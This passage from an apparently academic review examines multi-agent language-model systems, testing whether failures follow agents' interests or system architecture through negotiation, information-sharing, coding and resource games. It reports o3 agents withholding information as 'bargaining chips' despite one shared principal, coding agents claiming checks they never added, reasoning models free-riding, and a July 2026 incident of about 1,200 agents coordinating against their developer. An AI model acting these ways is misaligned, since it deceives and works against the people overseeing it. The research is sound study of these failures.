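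These calculations leave out the principals' interests, and for many products they do not need to include them. A company that buys a team of coding agents wants working software, and the agents normally have no other principal. Qi and colleagues similarly attribute the dominance of cooperative frameworks to the tendency of both benchmarks and applications to focus on completing a task. Designers of such products can reasonably start by assuming a common goal and concentrate on how to divide work among the agents and how errors spread between them.

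The assumption becomes risky when a designer applies the same methods to agents with different principals. Suppose three agents vote on which supplier makes the best component. If all three work for the buyer, each tries to pick the right one, and combining their votes may cancel out mistakes. If two of them work for one of the suppliers, a majority vote will reliably choose that supplier, even though the number of agents, the channels and the voting rule are the same.

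### Criticism from the older field

Another criticism, made in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025), is that many current systems are not multi-agent systems in the traditional sense. According to the summary in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026), the paper argues that language models have no native social behaviour and that developers should follow established multi-agent principles instead of inventing new frameworks. La Malfa et al. recommend training models explicitly to interact with other agents, in environments that use structured protocols and formal methods.

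If they are right, giving a language model the role of "negotiator" or "team member" does not make it good at negotiation or teamwork. Tran and colleagues similarly concede that developers do not, by default, design or train language models to communicate with one another. A survey that classifies systems by assigned roles may therefore describe the designers' hopes more accurately than the agents' behavior.

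La Malfa and co-authors also attribute many failures to "interagent misalignment". Qi and colleagues discuss a failure taxonomy with a category of the same name, which they interpret as a breakdown in coordination between agents. Despite the name, such a breakdown can occur without a conflict of interests, as when two coding agents both want a working product but one misunderstands what the other has finished. This is miscoordination in the 2025 risk taxonomy, and making the agents' goals more similar would not help.

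The criticism only indirectly supports classifying systems by interests. The older field distinguished benevolent agents from self-interested ones, so returning to its principles would bring back that distinction. But a designer could follow the advice on training and protocols without asking whom any agent serves.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* argues that social training is only one design choice. It argues that what agents do together depends on both what each model learned in training and the social situation in which it acts. Even agents built on the same model may differ in their prompts, the information they retrieve and their past interactions. This is a reason to test the agents themselves, whatever labels a designer uses.

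Leaving principals out of these labels will matter more as companies connect their agents to each other's. Google developed the Agent2Agent protocol so that agents on separate platforms could work together. Qi and colleagues say such standards can link agents from different organisations, but classify Agent2Agent as an "internal" protocol because it connects agents to other agents instead of to outside tools. By this definition, a message from one company's purchasing agent to another company's sales agent is internal.

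Even ordinary errors can be harder to trace when the agents have different principals. Qi and colleagues define *failure attribution* as a procedure that identifies the agent and step responsible for a failure from the system's configuration, the user's request and the complete record of what the agents did. A freight company that owns all six depots can usually have its engineers assemble that record. But if each depot has a different owner, each owner may hold only its own part of the record, and the company whose agent made the mistake has a reason not to share it.

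## What experiments show about interests and architecture

To test whether interests predict failures that architecture does not, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. Many tests of language-model agents give every team the same goal and compare models or team structures, so they cannot show whether interests also predict failures. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents test environments for agents that learn by trial and error, identifies a similar gap in research on mixed-motive games. Results under one type of reward need not hold under another, so the paper recommends running the same environment with several types.

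A few experiments with language models change only the agents' motives. These bear most directly on the question, although the researchers are usually the only real principals and the parties' payoffs exist only in the agents' instructions.

### Changing motives in a fixed negotiation

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise used to teach negotiation. Six parties discuss a construction project such as an airport. One proposes the project, another funds it, and the rest include beneficiaries, an environmental group and opponents. They have to settle five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score of up to 100 for every deal and a minimum score it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. In the base game, 55 deals succeed,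 and 12 of these satisfy all six parties.

The agents took turns for 24 rounds, and then the proposer made a final offer. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept the scores and the procedure the same and changed only the instructions about motives. Compromising agents were told to accommodate the others and to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. Greedy agents were told to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. An adversarial agent was told to sabotage the negotiation, and would score more if the negotiation failed. No agent knew the others' motives.

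If the scores stand for the principals' payoffs, the principals have the same mixed interests in every version. The instructions change how much weight an agent gives its own score, much like α in Hao and colleagues' formula. The experiment therefore tests whether the agents' objectives matter when the architecture and the principals' interests are fixed.

Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two other models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a successful deal:

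| Agents' motives | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Environmental group greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Proposer greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two beneficiaries greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| One saboteur, free to choose a victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| One saboteur, with a set victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

With GPT-4, every departure from compromise lowered the success rate. The replication, which used GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, had mixed results. A greedy proposer lowered success for both models, and Qwen2.5-72B's success fell drastically when every party was greedy. But when only the environmental group was greedy, both models reached more deals than when every party sought compromise, and GPT-4o mini also did better with a saboteur. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may concede earlier, or form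 broader coalitions, when they face one stubborn opponent. They regard the harm from greed and sabotage as confirmed, but their figures support this only when the proposer or every party is greedy.

Each figure comes from about 20 negotiations, so a difference of less than 25 to 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance. That includes GPT-4's fall from 81% to 57%, but its fall to 27% is well above that threshold.

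Architecture also affects how much harm a motive does. The proposer has a veto and makes the final offer, so its greed lowered the GPT-4 group's result by 54 points, compared with 24 for the environmental group's greed. The agent that distributed supplies had similar leverage in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated hospital. To anticipate this, a designer would have needed to know both the agents' motives and their positions.

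The success rate is an imperfect measure of conflict. When the agents are compromising or greedy, a failed negotiation counts as conflict under the 2025 taxonomy, because 12 deals would have satisfied all six parties. A failure caused by a saboteur does not count, because any deal would have left the saboteur worse off, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier. The success rate also doesn't measure losses within successful deals. A greedy agent sometimes did well at the other parties' expense, and a saboteur with a specific target lowered that party's score in the final deal.

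### Motives compared with other influences

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the agents' motives. When Abdelnabi and colleagues varied the reasoning steps they gave to GPT-4 agents that were willing to compromise, success ranged from 15% to 81%. In one comparison, they asked each agent to write out three candidate deals above its own minimum before choosing one. This step was meant to help the agents think, but its effect was similar to that of greed. Success was 15% with the step and 45% without it, apparently because the agents became attached to deals that scored well for themselves.

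Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four such steps. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 80% to 95%. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that agents have conflicting motives.

They also found two errors in the original program that could inflate success rates. If the final offer was unreadable, the program used the proposer's last readable one, and it also lowered the proposer's minimum by ten points. These errors affect the absolute success rates more clearly than the comparison between motives.

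Abdelnabi and colleagues came closer to changing the principals' interests when they raised the parties' minimum scores. GPT-4 succeeded 81% of the time with 55 acceptable deals, 65% with 30, and 30% with 17. The agents' instructions to compromise and the order of play stayed the same, so the fall came from the payoffs. But raising the minimums also makes an acceptable deal harder to find, because it reduces the share of the 720 possible deals that are acceptable from 7.6% to 2.4%. Some of the failures may therefore have happened because the agents didn't find an acceptable deal, which could also have happened to a single agent that knew every party's scores.

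### Paying agents to share information

Searching for a deal takes skill, so Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed an experiment in which cooperating was free and the best strategy was obvious. Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Agents can see who holds each piece, ask for it, and send copies of their own pieces at no cost. A completed task earns $10,000, and every agent is instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue.

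This system has a single principal, so classifying by the number of principals puts it under common interests. Even an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no reason to withhold anything, because sending a copy would not reduce that revenue, but it would have no reason to help either.

Yadav and colleagues then added a bonus of $1,000 for each piece that an agent truthfully shared, which gave selfish agents a reason to help. In another version, they left the payoffs alone and spelled out the best policy: request everything you need, answer requests, and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. The table gives each group's output as a percentage of that number:

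| Model | Original instructions | With bonus | With written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 80 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 62 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 60 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 67 | 77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 33 | 37 |
| o3 | 17 | 49 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, and o3's private notes suggest why. Each agent wrote such notes before acting, and 39% of o3's contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The same analysis found no such plans in the notes of Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it, but o3's notes are consistent with its behaviour and its response to the bonus.

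Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When a program answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all achieved over 90% of the best possible output. When the program made the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, all three fell below 20%. The researchers conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information.

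This conclusion is convincing for o3 but less so for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. In the original version o3-mini answered 95% of requests truthfully, and automating the requests lowered its group's output from 50% to 17%. The automation may have changed its behaviour, perhaps by sending it more requests. GPT-5-mini gained more from the written policy than from the bonus, but one would expect the bonus to help more if its main problem were a lack of incentive.

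The o3 agents had one principal and shared instructions, but they bargained like rival companies. This resembles the earlier example of coding agents that acquired a preference for finishing quickly. The remedy was also similar, in that changing the incentives worked better than clarifying the instructions. Classifying the system by its principals' interests would not have predicted the problem, and neither would classifying it by architecture, since all eight models worked in the same structure.

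### Changing structure while interests stay the same

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what teams lose when their members have the same interests but different information. In two of the three kinds of task, a pair of agents plans a menu for guests. Each agent knows only some of the ingredients in stock and the guests' preferences, either as numbers or partly through verbal descriptions. In the third, a leader and two workers divide up ten tasks, and the leader makes the final decision. The agents talk for up to six rounds and all receive the same reward.

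For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave one agent all the information and let it decide alone. Each cell below gives the team's average reward first and the single agent's second, as percentages of the maximum. These results are from tests in which the agents had no calculator or other tools:

| Model | Menu from numbers | Menu from descriptions | Dividing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96, 97 | 56, 91 | 80, 92 |
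| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88, 97 | 78, 92 | 53, 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92, 96 | 65, 76 | 60, 59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12, 95 | 28, 85 | 50, 41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29, 92 | 30, 81 | 55, 57 |

GPT-4.1-mini scored 83 points lower on the first task when two agents had to pool information, although neither had anything to gain by misleading the other. But the team did better than the single agent when dividing tasks. With tools, Qwen3-30B also did better as a team on this task, scoring 60 compared with 36 for the single agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion can give agents a chance to notice mistakes.

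These differences are as large as most of those caused by changing motives in the negotiation game, so anyone deciding whether to divide a job among agents that share a goal needs to consider structure. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pattern of channels, because the single agent also received information that had already been combined correctly.

Coding agents have similar trouble working together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks that eight experienced programmers helped create from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents usually need to edit overlapping code. They work in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their changes merge and the result passes the tests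 for both features.

Khatua and colleagues tested two agents that each had to get their own feature into a merged program. The agents' goals were compatible, though not strictly identical, and neither agent could gain by making the other fail. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that had to add both features. The researchers call this the "curse of coordination".

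In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each additional agent brought another feature, success would have fallen somewhat even without coordination problems. If features succeed independently, a 69% success rate for two implies an 83% success rate for each. Three would then all succeed 57% of the time, and four 47%. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another.

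### Honest messages that do not help

The agents in *CooperBench* had no reason to lie to each other, but their messages still weren't useful. They spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, yet success rates did not change significantly when Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool.

Messages did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, the agents' changes conflicted in 29% of cases, compared with 52% otherwise. But code changes that merge without conflict can still fail to work together. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

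Khatua and colleagues also read the records of 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, an agent explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as though it had not. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents did not exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

These agents broke promises even though they had nothing to gain by it. In one case, an agent promised to add a check to the program and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Unreliability like this can look like bad faith to a company that sees it between its own agent and a supplier's. The two problems need different remedies, because a contract penalty will not make an agent able to keep track of its work.

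Khatua and colleagues suggest that models' training may contribute to the first problem. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot check. This is sensible with a stranger, but it makes it hard for a model to rely on a partner whose copy of the program it cannot see. The researchers propose that agents send evidence of their changes, such as the relevant lines of code. This would also help if the partner worked for a competitor, so some remedies are useful whether or not the principals' interests agree.

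### Differences that neither classification captures

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with simulated drivers that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving conventions, which required it to move right, and another on Indian conventions, which required it to move left. A separate vision model described each scene to the drivers. The specialised drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

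The models in this test are several generations old, but its design is still informative. Both pairs of drivers had the same structure and the same goal, getting the vehicle through, so classifying them by interests or architecture could not explain why one pair failed about 15 times as often. The difference came from the conventions the drivers had learned.

Knowing that the drivers had a common interest would still help someone fix the problem. Neither driver gained by moving to a particular side, so a shared rule would be enough, without fines or monitoring. If each convention let one driver reach its destination sooner, a rule alone might not work.

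*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar result in a much larger group. The researchers placed 625 agents on a grid in which each interacted with about four neighbours. Levels of cooperation differed markedly between models, although the incentives and the network were the same. The researchers conclude that one language model cannot stand in for another in such simulations. A designer who replaces the model behind a system's agents may therefore change how they cooperate, even if the principals, payoffs and channels stay the same.

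### Does capability reduce one kind of failure and not the other?

Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, but they warn that greater capability could make conflict worse. The experiments only partly support the first prediction. In the menu task with numbers, GPT-5.1's team lost one point by having to pool information, while GPT-4.1-mini's lost 83. But in the version with verbal descriptions, GPT-5.1's team lost 35 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2's lost 14.

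In *CooperBench*, the strongest coding models had a larger gap between individual and joint success than the two Qwen models, mainly because the Qwen models did badly even alone. The stronger models were better at programming, but this advantage did not fully carry over to working with a partner. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, where one agent often succeeded alone but two had little effort left for coordination.

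Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between models' performance on the information-sharing task and their general capability, as measured by a ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, and point out that o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. But eight models are too few to establish this, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8.

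The language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that worked together against their developer's intentions in July 2026 suggest that newer agents can coordinate well on a large scale. But that incident was not a controlled test, and it does not show how often such agents fail.

Evidence on conflict comes from the negotiation game, in which Carrasco Pollo and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-72B, which they regard as the stronger model. When everyone compromised, Qwen2.5-72B reached a deal in 85% of negotiations and GPT-4o mini in 55%. When everyone was greedy, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell to 15%, while GPT-4o mini's was 50%. Qwen2.5-72B was also better at acting greedily. When only the environmental group was greedy, the gap between its score and the score for all the negotiators was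 about 25 points with Qwen2.5-72B and about 13 with GPT-4o mini.

This suggests that capability makes agents better at pursuing whatever objective they have. The result fits the prediction, but it comes from two models that also differ in other ways. GPT-4's decline under universal greed, from 81% to 26%, also fits the prediction.

More capable agents can also help parties with mixed interests if the agents are willing to compromise. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 95% and 90% of such negotiations. They satisfied all six parties in 55% and 65% of them, respectively, compared with 33% for GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did not test these models with greedy motives, so it is unclear whether they would have shown the same pattern as Qwen2.5-72B.

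A weak agent can harm a group as much as a greedy one. In another of Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests, replacing only the proposer with GPT-3.5 lowered the success rate from 81% to 50%, even though all the agents were still instructed to compromise. Upgrading the proposer would be the obvious remedy here, but it might not help a group whose proposer was greedy.

Games about shared resources give further evidence that capability does not prevent conflict. In a *public goods game*, players choose how much to put into a common pot, which is multiplied and then split equally. If four players share a pot that doubles, each token contributed returns half a token to the contributor and two to the group as a whole. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length often contribute nothing in such games. One such model, o1-mini, gave maximising its own payoff as the reason.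 The paper concludes that reliable cooperation depends less on general reasoning than on concern for others.

In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and co-authors, groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, it covered 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, and without a version in which the agents share all their gains, one cannot tell how many collapses came from selfish incentives and how many from poor planning.

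Together, these results support a narrower form of the prediction. More capable agents are likely to lose less through miscoordination on tasks where exchanging facts is enough, though they may still break promises or misunderstand one another. In mixed-motive settings, the effect of capability depends on the agents' goals. Stronger agents may find better compromises or exploit others more effectively.

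### Do agents act on the payoffs in their prompts?

These experiments assume that an agent instructed to value an outcome will behave as though it had a stake in it. But a language model has learned from human writing how people in various roles usually behave, so an agent representing an environmental group might do what such a negotiator would typically do, without working out which deal scores highest. If so, a table of payoffs could describe the game accurately and still be a poor guide to how the models behave.

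If agents maximise payoffs, changing the payoffs should change their choices, while changing the story should not. If they follow norms, the story and the phrasing may matter more than the payoffs.

Some evidence suggests that payoffs influence how agents behave. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents argued for or against strong environmental protection according to their scores, rather than simply favouring whatever sounded most virtuous. When the researchers renamed the parties and issues in the base game but kept the scores, the success rate was 86%, close to the original 81%. Yadav and colleagues' bonus also led some models to send useful information before anyone asked for it.

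The test with new names was mild, because the rewritten game kept the same relationships between parties and issues. All five original games are about construction projects. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the original prompt to generate ten more, all ten were also about construction. They got other subjects, such as a military budget or a conference, only after removing words like "project" and "resources" from the prompt. Agents that act consistently with their scores in one kind of story might not do so in a very different one.

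Norms explain other results better. Yadav and colleagues cite a finding from GovSim that agents preserved a shared resource better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did, even though the prompt didn't change the payoffs. In their own experiment, hiding the other agents' revenue, the system's public messages and each agent's past notes raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. None of this information affected how much a task was worth. A table of revenues may have led some models to treat the task as a contest, though removing the notes could also have affected their planning.

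The o3 agents are harder to classify. They talked about leverage in a game that gave them nothing to bargain for, so they were not maximising either the group's revenue or their own. They may have been imitating traders, but a small payment changed their behaviour more than explicit instructions did, so payoffs evidently had some influence too.

Models may also differ in how far they act on payoffs. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 failed to turn instructions about greed or sabotage into suitable proposals, but GPT-4 succeeded. If this pattern holds more generally, weak models may look cooperative in mixed-motive games only because they cannot work out how to be selfish. A similar effect may explain why reasoning models free-ride, since a model that calculates for longer may be more likely to find that contributing lowers its own payoff. A system that behaves well with one generation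 of models could then behave worse with the next, even if its incentives stay the same.

Small, stylised games also leave out much of what affects deployed agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' behaviour depends so much on context that results from negotiation games may not carry over to real deployments. A company's agent might have a long history with the other side, access to the company's accounts and a manager who reviews its offers. Any of these could matter more than a prompt telling a simulated negotiator to be greedy.

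Experiments can make the stakes less artificial by using tasks that models already care about, in the limited sense that they consistently prefer some to others. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), a model chooses the work that it and another model will do. It can keep more of its preferred task, or accept some of a less preferred one so that the other model gets more of what it prefers. The researchers can measure the model's willingness to help by varying how much it gives up and how much the other gains.

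Researchers vary the conditions under which a model chooses whether to help another model. In one condition, the other model will never learn of the decision. In another, future partners will see a record of the model's decisions. A model that helps only when its choices are public may be protecting its reputation to gain later payoffs. If it helps just as much in private, a learned norm or real concern for the other model becomes a better explanation.

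This design avoids invented scores, but the preferences involved are the model's own. It cannot show how well an agent would represent a manufacturer that stands to lose money, or how a competitor's agent would respond. Testing that would require principals who have something to gain or lose and who let their agents negotiate under more than one set of incentives.
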